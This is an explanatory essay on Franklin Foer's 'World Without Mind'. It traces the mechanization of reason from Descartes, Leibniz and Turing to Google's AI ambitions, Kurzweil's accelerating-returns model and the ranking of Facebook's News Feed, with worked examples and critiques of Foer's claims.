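# Franklin Foer on algorithms, artificial intelligence and the automation of thought

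## Foer's book and its history of mechanical reasoning

Penguin Press published *World Without Mind: The Existential Threat of Big Tech*, by the American journalist Franklin Foer, in September 2017. Foer writes for The Atlantic and edited The New Republic, a small magazine of politics and culture, from 2006 to 2010. He returned as its editor in 2012, when Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, bought the magazine. Foer left in December 2014 after a quarrel with Hughes over web traffic, and most of the senior staff left with him.

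The book is mainly about Google, Facebook and Amazon. Foer argues that these companies are doing to thought what earlier engineers did to physical labour, and that people who hand their judgment to a machine hand it to the company that runs it. When Andrew Keen suggested in *Franklin Foer on the Existential Threat of Big Tech* that the argument might be overdramatic, Foer replied that he meant "existential" literally, though not in the sense of extinction. He said that older tools extended people's powers, while the new ones filter what people see of the world, will soon sit inside their bodies, and "will change what it means to be human".

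Much of the book is intellectual history. Foer uses it to present the products of Google and Facebook as part of an old project, with a doctrine behind it, to mechanize reason, rather than as mere conveniences that sold well. He starts the story in the seventeenth century.

### Descartes and the separable mind

René Descartes argued in the *Meditations* (1641) that he could clearly conceive of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and of his body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concluded that the mind is distinct from the body and could exist without it. Foer presents him as a seeker of pure mind, according to a review in The American Interest. In *The genius and stupidity of Silicon Valley*, The Week's columnist Damon Linker reports that Foer traces Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality to this view of the mind. As Linker explains it, if a mind merely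 occupies and steers a body, an engineer may hope to move the mind into something more durable.

That is half right, because Descartes did separate mind from body but also denied that a machine could ever reason. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a person. First, the machine would be unable to arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it. Second, it might do some things better than people do but would fail at others, because each of its actions would need its own special arrangement of parts, while reason works on every occasion. The idea of loading a mind into a computer therefore depends on a premise that Descartes rejected, that a mind is a pattern a machine can carry.

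Linker calls the Cartesian mind a fairy tale. He argues that hunger, fear and the prospect of death shape everything people care about, so if the mind of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, were transferred out of his body, it would no longer be Larry Page. This objection applies more to the engineers than to Descartes, who wrote in the Sixth Meditation that he was mingled with his body, not lodged in it like a sailor in a ship, since he felt its injuries as pain.

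Foer's history also depends on the idea that thinking is a kind of operation that mechanical parts could carry out. Thomas Hobbes stated it in *Leviathan* (1651), where he described reasoning as adding and subtracting names. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz turned it into a research programme.

### Leibniz's arithmetic of concepts

Foer calls Leibniz (1646–1716) "a prophet of the digital age". According to *The Hive Mind*, a 2018 review in the Dublin Review of Books, Foer credits him with the insight behind the engineering mindset, that reasoning can be broken into small pieces which a procedure can then combine. The review stresses that Leibniz, who grew up in the aftermath of the Thirty Years' War, was motivated by a wish to reunite Catholics and Protestants. A method that settled disputes by calculation would remove their reasons to fight.

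The original sources support Foer's account of Leibniz's ambition. Leibniz built a calculating machine, the stepped reckoner, and Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* opens its history of computing with him. An excerpt on the publisher Macmillan's site quotes his plan to work out the truths of morality and metaphysics "by an infallible calculus", with prime numbers standing for basic concepts.

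In papers of April 1679 he showed how this might work. He assigned each simple concept a prime number and each compound concept the product of its parts' numbers. If *animal* is 2 and *rational* is 3, then *human*, traditionally defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, and "all animals are human" is false because 2 is not divisible by 6. A clerk could check either sentence by division without knowing what the words meant.

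The method also works for chains of inference. Suppose *animal* is itself a compound of *living* (2) and *sentient* (5), which makes it 10, and *human* is 30. Since 2 divides 10 and 10 divides 30, 2 must divide 30. "All humans are living things" therefore follows by arithmetic alone from "all animals are living things" and "all humans are animals."

A single number can't express denials, because it records what a concept includes but not what it excludes. Suppose *stone* is 7 and *human* is 30. Neither number divides the other, but this doesn't show that no human is a stone. The numbers for *sentient* and *rational* don't divide each other either, and a creature can be both. Leibniz saw this and, in the same month, gave each concept two numbers, one for the traits it includes and one for the traits it excludes. "No human is a stone" then holds if some prime is a factor of both the number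 for what one concept includes and the number for what the other excludes.

With that repair, the arithmetic handles the traditional logic of "all", "some" and "no". But Leibniz never produced the list of primes. Somebody has to decide which concepts are simple and what the others consist of, and the number for *animal* in the example above had to change as soon as anyone asked what an animal is. Catholics and Protestants actually disagreed about *justice* and *grace*, and they would have had to settle that dispute before they could agree on the numbers. The calculation is mechanical, but it depends on judgments made in assigning the numbers, where they are harder to see. Foer later makes much the same complaint about technology companies.

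Leibniz, whom Foer makes the prophet of mechanical thought, held that a machine could make inferences but could not have experiences. That also makes him an awkward predecessor for anyone who thinks a machine could have a mind. In a passage of the *Monadology* (1714) that RealClearBooks' *Escaping the Mind Machine* (2024) quotes, he imagines a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor can walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception.

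### Turing's machine and its limit

Foer next discusses the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). The American Interest quotes the book as saying that Turing in 1935 "conceived of something he called the Logical Computing Machine", which became the blueprint for the digital revolution. The year is fair for the idea, but the paper, "On Computable Numbers", dates from 1936–7, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, and the name "Logical Computing Machine" comes from Turing's later writing.

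The machine is imaginary. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and The New York Review of Books describes it as working by applying a finite number of rules one after another, as in a game. At each step the machine reads one cell, and a table of rules determines, from the symbol there and the machine's current state, which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing modelled this on a human clerk working with pencil and paper, and he argued that anything the clerk could compute by rule could also be computed by some such machine.

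He then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. A table of rules is a string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing designed a *universal* machine that reads the table of any other machine and carries out its steps. This is the idea behind a computer that changes its job when it loads a different program, which is why Foer's word "blueprint" is reasonable.

Turing had a different purpose, however. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement in the standard language of logic is provable. This was a modern version of Leibniz's hope. Turing proved that no such procedure exists, and the American logician Alonzo Church proved it independently, by a different method, at about the same time.

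The version of the argument now found in textbooks starts by assuming that a program H can examine any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D runs forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H's result is that it won't, and runs forever if H's result is that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. Turing finally translated questions about what a machine will do into statements of logic. A procedure that decided every statement of logic would therefore also decide every question about machines, which no procedure can do.

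Part of Leibniz's programme survives this. A machine can check a proof line by line. It can also go through all possible proofs in order, and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But if a statement has no proof, the search may go on forever, and no general method can determine when to abandon it. Leibniz's arithmetic of 1679 avoids this problem because it deals only with categories. The problem arises with statements about relations, such as "every number has a larger one", and mathematics can hardly do without them.

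The theorem applies to every method that works by following rules, whether a person or a machine follows them, so none of this shows that only humans can reason. Turing himself did not think the theorem showed that people were superior.

Foer also says that for Turing the computer "was also a child, a being capable of learning". The idea comes from Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which presents it as a proposed method of programming. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate about sixty people would need fifty years, provided that they threw nothing away. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and teaching it with rewards and punishments. He had tried this on a small scale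 and admitted that the result was not really a success. He also noted that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

### Recipes, and programs that nobody wrote

*The Hive Mind* reports that Foer defines an algorithm as a series of precise steps that one can follow mindlessly. According to another review, the Dublin Review of Books' *Saving the Mind from Big Tech*, Foer considers an algorithm a glorified recipe and thinks programmers with an inferiority complex adopted the grander word to borrow the prestige of mathematics.

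The definition is sound, and the oldest famous example, Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, shows what "mindlessly" means. The method dates from about 300 BC. To apply it to 48 and 18, you divide 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Euclid proved that the method always works, but a child can follow it without knowing why.

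This counts against Foer's story about the programmers. Their subject grew out of Turing's paper, which was mathematics, and the claim that a given algorithm always finds the right answer is often a theorem. Foer would need evidence that the programmers were motivated by envy. His skepticism is much more justified for the programs he has in mind. Unlike the question about 48 and 18, the question of which post a Facebook user should see first has no correct answer, so no one can prove that a program found it. The program carries out its steps exactly, but the company chose their aim, and calling the result mathematical gives that choice an authority that only the execution deserves.

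Foer is less reliable on the history of the word "algorithm". Steven Poole (2017), in *Big Tech's Heavy Hand*, complains that Foer seems to think the word is recent jargon when it dates from the nineteenth century. The word is even older than Poole says. It comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in ninth-century Baghdad, and Leibniz used a Latin form of it in 1684 for the rules of his calculus. The American Interest interprets Foer as saying that Leibniz originated the algorithm itself, but Euclid's algorithm is much older. *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that people have run algorithms on paper for many centuries, and places the crisis at the moment when algorithms moved beyond narrow problems and began to structure social life. This expresses Foer's point better than his own history of the word does.

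A harder problem is a sentence from the book that Brooke Gladstone, a host of the public radio programme On the Media, read back to Foer. He writes that an algorithm "mindlessly implements its procedures and learns to see new patterns in the data", while reflecting the minds of its creators. The two halves describe different ways of making a program.

In the older way of filtering junk mail, a programmer writes the rule, such as "discard any message that contains the word 'free' and comes from a stranger". Anyone can read the rule, and anyone who dislikes it knows whom to ask. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure for adjusting numbers and supplies examples. A simple filter might have two numbers, one for "free" and one for "known sender", both starting at zero. It adds up the numbers that apply to a message and marks the message as junk if the total is above zero.

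The first example is a junk message from a stranger that contains "free". The total is 0, so the filter wrongly lets it through, and the procedure adds 1 to the number for "free". The second is a friend's message that also contains "free". The total is now 1, so the filter wrongly discards it, and the procedure subtracts 1 from both numbers, leaving 0 for "free" and −1 for "known sender". When the first message comes round again, the total is 0, so the filter makes the same mistake as before and the procedure raises the number for "free" back to 1. From then on the filter gets both messages right, using something close to the programmer's rule without anyone having written it.

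Real systems adjust millions or billions of such numbers, and their makers often cannot say what any one of them does, so Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher has turned out to be accurate. The writer Andrew Smith says in his notes that the data in effect becomes the code. Foer's definition still fits the procedure that adjusts the numbers and the arithmetic that the finished filter performs, but not how the filter came to treat friends differently from strangers, because nobody wrote a step telling it to do that.

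The difference between hand-written rules and learned systems matters when Foer assigns blame for bias. He told On the Media that algorithms can replicate the racial and gender biases of the engineers who create them. This describes hand-written rules well, but learned systems more often pick up prejudice already present in their data, as Poole points out. A company whose engineers have no prejudices can still build a system that copies prejudiced past decisions. (Poole also notes that Foer describes Google's artificial "brain" as "unhindered by human bias", which is hard to reconcile with the sentence that Gladstone read out.) Foer is right that the trainers' motives affect the system, because engineers still pick the examples and decide what counts as a mistake, but reading the code would not reveal those motives.

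### Rule by engineers

Foer also traces a political history. In the passage that On the Media quotes, he calls Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, "the heir to a long political tradition" and says the West has dreamed for two centuries of replacing its politicians with engineers, "rule by slide rule". He told the programme that the dream arose from the chaos of the French Revolution, when people craved order, and that the philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) wanted engineers to run governments. In the United States, the tradition leads to Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer who became president in 1929.

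Foer simplifies Comte. Comte wanted a science of society to replace the quarrels of the revolutionary years, but he wanted bankers and industrialists to govern and scientific thinkers to hold moral authority. Engineers would be intermediaries who turned theory into practice. Hoover is also an ambiguous example. He had an engineer's training and reputation, but the Depression began in his first year as president, and voters removed him in 1932.

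Hoover stood for office, and Comte published his scheme for others to accept or refuse. Zuckerberg, the tradition's supposed heir, gained his influence as people signed up for a free service. Foer describes a similarity of aims, which is a weaker claim than inheritance and does not require Zuckerberg to have read Comte. Foer's case is stronger on who benefits. He told On the Media that people in charge of such a system like to say that they run it in the name of science, "but really they're running a company to make a profit".

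Foer's claim about automation combines the two themes of machines that reason and engineers who govern. "What's getting automated right now isn't upper-body strength," he told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio programme. He said it was mental exercise. In *The Resistance*, an interview with Foer, Alex Tighe explains the argument that the Industrial Revolution automated physical processes and the digital revolution is now attempting to automate mental ones.

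This chronology is too neat. Leibniz showed his calculating machine in London in 1673, a century before James Watt's steam engines went on sale. In the 1790s, during the French Revolution, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables and organized the work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and a third group of sixty or more people, most of whom knew no other mathematics, only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who spent decades trying to build a mechanical computer, described the scheme in 1832 under the heading of the division of mental labour, and saw that a machine could do the third group's work.

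The mechanization of thought developed alongside the mechanization of work and borrowed its methods. Foer could accept that without weakening his argument much, since he fears a change in the kind of mental task being mechanized. De Prony's workers did sums, which anyone could check. Foer worries about people letting a machine decide what they read next or buy, and there is nothing to check those decisions against.

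## Google's plans for artificial intelligence and the influence of Ray Kurzweil

Foer thinks Google has gone further towards mechanizing thought than the other companies in his book. Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* quotes his statement that Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998, built the company to create machines that equal and eventually exceed human intelligence. If he is right, search is a means to this goal. According to The American Interest, Foer calls this goal the essence of Google's attempts to assemble a complete database of the world's knowledge and to train algorithms to find patterns.

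Page stated that goal early, but he came to it through search. In a joint interview with Brin in October 2000, published on the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, he said that they hadn't set out to build a search engine. In late 1995, as a graduate student at Stanford, he started collecting the links between web pages because nobody else seemed to be studying them and he hoped the work would lead to a dissertation. At the time, search engines ranked pages by how often a word appeared, so a search for "Stanford" returned random pages that mentioned Stanford. When Page ranked pages by the links leading to them, the university's own site came first. Brin was interested in finding patterns in large amounts of data, and the two realized that they had a better search engine.

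Page went on to say that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google". A perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. It could then answer almost any question, and Page thought that this would obviously make it intelligent. He added that Google was nowhere near this goal but could get closer in small steps, and that this was basically what the company worked on. Foer is therefore right about the ambition, though his word "built" suggests a plan that Page did not have in 1995.

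The best evidence about Google's book scanning comes from the historian George Dyson, who visited the company in October 2005, when publishers were suing over the project. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) reports that one of his hosts told him Google was scanning the books "to be read by an AI", not by people. This is one unnamed employee's remark, and Google did let people search the books. But the employee shrewdly identified a use for such a collection, since today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text.

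### What "AI complete" means

Foer calls Google's goal "AI complete", which he told Knowledge at Wharton means creating an artificial intelligence truly like a human one, with an understanding of language. Computer scientists instead apply the term to problems that would require general machine intelligence to solve fully. They modelled it on "NP-complete", which describes a family of problems so closely related that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all.

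Translation is the usual example. In the sentence "The men on the council refused the women a permit because they feared violence," "they" could refer to the men or the women. French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", so a translator must work out who was afraid, which takes knowledge of councils and protests as well as grammar. The label is informal, and nobody has proved that it applies to any problem.

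Because of this slip, Foer misses a good argument. Page's remark in 2000 amounts to saying that search is AI-complete in the technical sense, because a perfect search engine would need general intelligence. If so, a company would end up working on general intelligence even if it had no messianic founder and only wanted to sell more advertising beside better answers.

Poole also points out that Foer mistakes Google's ability to complete a half-typed search for artificial intelligence. The search engine merely offers the term that other users most often entered, which Poole calls "simply applied statistics". That was a fair correction in 2017, but the contrast between artificial intelligence and statistics is much weaker now, because Google's Gemini models learn largely by predicting the next piece of a text, which is also applied statistics, on a vast scale.

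### Page's guess about the brain

In *How Silicon Valley is erasing your individuality*, Foer (2017) uses a talk that Page gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2007 to show how Google's founders regard human beings. Foer quotes Page as saying "Your program algorithms aren't that complicated" and takes him to mean that the human body is a basic piece of code. Foer then asks why, if this is so, we shouldn't hasten the day when people become cyborgs.

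Page was more tentative than that. In the transcript on the blog linuxnotes (2007), he said the algorithms "probably" aren't that complicated and added, "That's my guess." Modha's report *Google and AI* (2007), written three days after the talk, also includes the word "probably".

Page argued that artificial intelligence would come from a lot of computation rather than clever algorithms. He based this on the size of human DNA, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and all of them take about 750 megabytes. Page put the figure at 600 megabytes after compression, less than a modern operating system. Since those instructions are enough to grow a brain, he reasoned, the brain's basic procedures can't be very long.

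Readers of Battelle Media's *Larry Page on AI* objected in the comments that DNA is not the program that runs a mind. They were right that DNA limits only the instructions for growing a brain, not what the brain contains after decades of experience. But machine learning has the same division, between a fairly short training program and the billions of numbers it adjusts to fit the data. Page's guess turned out to be a good forecast of how engineers would build AI. But it implies little about what a person is worth, and Foer himself made the step from "algorithms" to "cyborg".

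Foer's account of implants is better supported. He quotes Brin as musing about a little version of Google "that you just plug into your brain". Brin had talked to Newsweek in 2004 about having the world's information "directly attached to your brain", a remark that Punya Mishra (2010) repeats from an article by Nicholas Carr. According to Scientific American's *What Google Glass aspires to be*, Page told the journalist Steven Levy that eventually "you'll have an implant" that supplies the answer when you think about a fact. When Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, repeated Brin's idea in an interview, TechRadar's *Google wants to connect search 'straight to brain'* judged that he was joking, "Kind of." Still, both founders raised the idea more than once, and Google sells no such implant today.

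### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The Week reports that Foer traces Page's larger vision partly to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose work led to the flatbed scanner and a reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil believes that people will merge with machine intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He bases the date on his "law of accelerating returns". In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) writes that each stage of progress produces more capable methods, which people use to create the next stage.

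He gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Computing power grows in proportion to knowledge.

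Suppose knowledge starts at 100, V equals W, and each year adds a tenth of V to knowledge. Knowledge rises by 10 in the first year, to 110, by 11 in the second, to 121, and by 12.1 in the third. It doubles in a little over seven years and reaches about 11,700 after fifty.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on an assumption nobody has measured, that a unit of computing always yields the same gain in knowledge. Discoveries might get harder as the easy ones run out. If the yearly gain were the square root of V, knowledge would still grow by 10 in the first year, but after fifty years it would be only about 1,200. If the gain were proportional to V², starting at the same pace, knowledge would become infinite after ten years. Kurzweil considers equations of this last kind but rejects them because matter and energy are finite. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*,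 the roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that the infinity already appears somewhere between V = W and V = W², so a small change to the assumption can turn steady progress into an explosion.

Kurzweil thinks that computing power grows faster than a simple exponential, since the money spent on computing grows as well. He wrote in 2005 that it had doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century, and every year by the time of writing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and concludes that the Singularity is on schedule. Over eighteen years, that is one doubling every sixteen months, whereas doubling every year would have produced a gain of about 260,000 times. The growth was enormous and roughly exponential, but it slowed instead of accelerating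 as his theory required.

Kurzweil's two main predictions from the trend are that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will connect their brains to it and multiply their intelligence at least a millionfold. He stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he does not expect anything to become infinite.

Physical limits could break the trend. Transistors cannot shrink forever, though Kurzweil replies that the cost of computing was falling exponentially before transistors existed, and he expects another technology to succeed them. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of the 2024 book, doubts that energy and material supplies will keep up. It notes that a 1960s telephone contained ten common elements, while a mobile phone contains more than fifty, including rare earths.

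In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, the science writer Adam Becker disputes Kurzweil's historical evidence. Kurzweil charts milestones from the first cells to the computer and finds that they come faster and faster. Becker objects that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. People remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so a historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart with milestones coming faster towards 1900.

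Someone still has to find the methods that turn cheap computing into intelligence, and the price of a calculation doesn't determine when that will happen.

### A religion and its high priest

According to The American Interest, Foer writes that AI is "a theological pursuit" for some important engineers, and that Kurzweil is the "high priest" of their religion. The comparison is understandable, because Kurzweil promises an end to death and gives a date for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his plan to have an AI re-create his father, who died in 1970, using fifty boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him.

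Kurzweil, Brin and Dyson had used religious language about technology before Foer did. Kurzweil (2005) titled a section of *The Singularity Is Near* "The Singularity as Transcendence", and described the religion of his upbringing as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". Brin once said that the perfect search engine "would be like the mind of God", according to Khaosod English's *How Humans Fit Into Google's Machine Future* (2019). When Dyson visited Google, he felt he was entering a cathedral while masons were still building it.

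Kurzweil's forecasts could be true even if they sound religious, and they can be tested because they have dates. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he predicted that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it could not.

Foer fears that people who believe they are on a messianic mission will disregard law, ethics and what they might be destroying. His case does not rest on the forecast of the Singularity, which he told Knowledge at Wharton was "a bit of sci-fi fantasy" that did not concern him. Google's book scanning is a natural test of his claim. The company copied millions of books without asking their authors, which fits Foer's description. It acted before the law was clear, but an American appeals court held in 2015 that the copying was fair use.

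### Did Kurzweil shape Google?

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil pointed out on her blog mathbabe (2013) that, despite this title, he was not in charge of everyone in engineering. She saw him as a "thought leader" hired because he agreed with the company's leadership. By 2024 he was a "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". His group's best-known product at Google is a version of Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to messages.

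The dates are also evidence against the idea that Kurzweil set the strategy. Page, whose father was a professor of computer science and AI, gave the "ultimate version of Google" interview twelve years before he hired Kurzweil. Levy's history of the company, which The Marginalian (2011) quotes, already describes "a giant artificial intelligence learning machine" as one of Google's goals. The company started Google Brain, its large neural network project, in 2011 and bought DeepMind, the London laboratory at the centre of its present AI work, in 2014.

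Kurzweil may have influenced Page earlier, through his books or in conversation. Press and Appearances' *Enthusiasts and skeptics debate artificial intelligence* (2014) summarizes an account in which Kurzweil, who had talked with Page for years, calls him "a fan". When Kurzweil said he wanted to re-create human intelligence and combine it with very large amounts of data, Page asked why he didn't do it at Google. Page seems to have been recruiting someone who already shared his aims. I know of no decision about Google's strategy that anyone has traced to Kurzweil.

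Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which appeared a few weeks before Foer's, gives better evidence for Foer's view of Page than Page's guess about the length of the brain's algorithms does. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark recounts Page arguing passionately in conversation that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution", and that restraining it would be wrong.

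### Businesses or missionaries

In his review for Columbia Magazine, the law professor Tim Wu raises the objection that most people think of technology companies as businesses, not missionaries. Amazon wants to sell things and Facebook wants to show advertisements. Wu replies that tools shape the people who use them, that most people's tools now come from a few companies, and that technology always embodies an ideology. He compares the companies' ambitions with Henry Ford's "at his most spiritual".

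The reply about tools is persuasive, but it would hold even if the people running these companies cared only about profit. It therefore supports Foer's worry about influence but not his account of motive. Google's record with advertising favours the objection on motive, because the company chose income over its founders' stated conviction. As students, Page and Brin wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased" towards advertisers, a passage that The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) quotes against them. Google began selling search advertisements in 2000, and its revenue from them rose from $80 million that year, by Page's account, to just under $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

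Yet the founders kept voting control of the company, which lets them pay for projects that ordinary shareholders might refuse. Google appears to have earned its money from advertising and spent some of it on a mission.

In WBUR's *Franklin Foer On The Cyborg Future* (2017), Foer defends himself by saying that he is only "reading back the things that they themselves say". This is fair for the implants and the ultimate search engine, but not for the 2007 talk, where he dropped Page's "probably" and drew a conclusion that Page had not drawn. He also reads a lot into Page's preference for cooperation over competition, which he calls a statement of Google's intent to impose its "theological convictions on the world".

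### The industry in 2026

Google's Gemini 4 comes close to the machine Page described in 2000. It takes a question in ordinary words, works out what the user wants and composes an answer. Many critics in 2005 thought Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was far too early, but it now looks cautious compared with some forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

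Kurzweil's feedback loop is visible too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Foer was too quick to dismiss this half of Kurzweil's vision as science fiction. The other half, in which people merge with the machines by 2045, also depends on advances in biology and brain implants, for which better language models are only indirect evidence.

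Foer misjudged the competition more seriously. He told Knowledge at Wharton that mastery of data and AI gave Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple an advantage that compounded over time, and that people might already have given up chasing them. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes his prediction that no rival will ever match Google's search results, because none can match its record of past searches. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic (founded in 2021) and OpenAI (founded in 2015) first and second. Neither company is among Foer's four.

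The reviewer for The American Interest saw this possibility in 2017. Foer had taken from Wu the idea that information companies go through a cycle and end as entrenched giants. The reviewer pointed out that in Wu's final stage the giants also become unimaginative and slow, which makes them vulnerable to newcomers. Page knew the danger and discussed with Fortune (2014) why dominant technology companies fade. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, the first hugely popular chatbot.

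The newcomers did this without Google's record of searches, which Foer thought was a decisive advantage. It mattered less than he expected because they trained their models mainly on text from the web and other collections. Google still has about 90 per cent of the search market, and its Gemini 4 is among the strongest models available. The newcomers also depend on the older giants. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI.

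Foer's description of companies with a mission also fits the newcomers better than it fits Google. Page and Brin came to artificial intelligence through a search engine, while OpenAI's founders said from the start that they wanted to develop machine intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk, one of those founders, has said that he joined partly because Page seemed too relaxed about the dangers of artificial intelligence.

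## How algorithms come to make choices for people

Foer's main example of a machine that chooses for people is Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts a user sees on opening the site. In the book, excerpted by Gizmodo, he writes that algorithms "are meant to erode free will, to relieve humans of the burden of choosing". In a Salon interview, *Franklin Foer's "World Without Mind" describes how algorithms erode free will* (2017), he explained that algorithms create "an architecture for the choices that we make". Amazon, for instance, offers a shopper A or B instead of the whole range of products.

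Foer combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that algorithms narrow people's options, that they change people's behaviour, and that they take away free will. A shopper with fewer options, for example, can still choose freely among them.

### EdgeRank

Facebook launched News Feed in 2006. According to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, the Facebook executive Chris Cox recalled that he and a colleague first adjusted the ranking by hand, "turning knobs" to show a few more photos or fewer posts from other apps, often in response to angry emails. Foer's image of engineers turning the dials of an early computer is close to how the feed began.

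A formula called EdgeRank replaced the knobs. Facebook called each interaction with a post an "edge", whether someone published the post, liked it or commented on it. The Next Web (2011) used the formula to explain to users why some of their friends never saw their updates:

score of a post = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person behind the interaction. Weight depends on the type of interaction, and time decay shrinks as the interaction gets older. The Σ means the system adds up the results for all interactions with a post.

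Suppose Ana has two posts waiting, and Facebook uses these invented numbers:

| Post | Interaction | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Her sister published it yesterday | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Joke | A former colleague published it today | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Joke | A friend commented on it today | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

The joke scores 3.0 and the photo 2.0, so Ana sees the joke first. If Facebook cut the weight of a comment from 4 to 1, the joke would score 1.5 and Ana would see the photo first, even though she and her friends had done nothing differently.

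The system also records what Ana does next. If she likes the joke, her affinity for the colleague might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and his next post would start with 2.0 points instead of 1.0. If she stops scrolling before she reaches her sister's photo, she can't like it, and her affinity for her sister doesn't rise. The system therefore ranks posts using behaviour that its earlier rankings influenced.

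### Feeds that learn

Facebook dropped EdgeRank around the start of 2011 for a system that used machine learning. By 2013 a typical user had about 1,500 posts waiting at each visit, and the Facebook engineer Lars Backstrom told MarTech that the model contained as many as 100,000 weights. Foer writes of more than 100,000 "signals", but a signal is a fact about a post or a user, such as the post's age, while a weight is a learned number, like those in the junk-mail filter. These learned numbers are probably a bigger reason why the feed is hard to understand than the one Foer gives, which is that engineers have piled up sixty million lines of code in layers.

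Facebook (2021) described a later version in detail. The system gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the user's last visit, along with older ones the user missed. A simple model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one, and the system combines the predictions into a score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + …

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the value Facebook gives to that action. A last pass adds variety, so the user doesn't get one video after another.

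The values matter as much as they did in EdgeRank. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's video and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, but a 10 per cent chance of liking a news article and a 5 per cent chance of sharing it. If a like counts 1 and a share counts 3, the video ranks higher, with a score of 0.33 to the article's 0.25. If a share counts 10, the article ranks higher, with 0.60 to the video's 0.40.

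Facebook says it uses surveys to find out which actions people consider meaningful. But Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from leaked documents that from 2017 the company counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the angry face's value to zero.

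Today's feeds also rely less on posts from friends than the feed Foer described. Meta's *Explaining ranking* describes separate AI systems for ranking posts from a user's connections and recommended posts from strangers. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further in replacing rules with machine learning. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X uses a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model to predict how users will respond, without the hand-made features that engineers used to supply. People still have to decide which responses count in a post's favour.

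### Films, shopping and loans

In 2003, the Amazon engineers Linden, Smith and York explained the company's recommendation system in *Amazon.com Recommendations*. The system works out in advance which products the same customers tend to buy, then looks up the products that go with a shopper's earlier purchases. The shopper can still search for and buy anything else in the catalogue.

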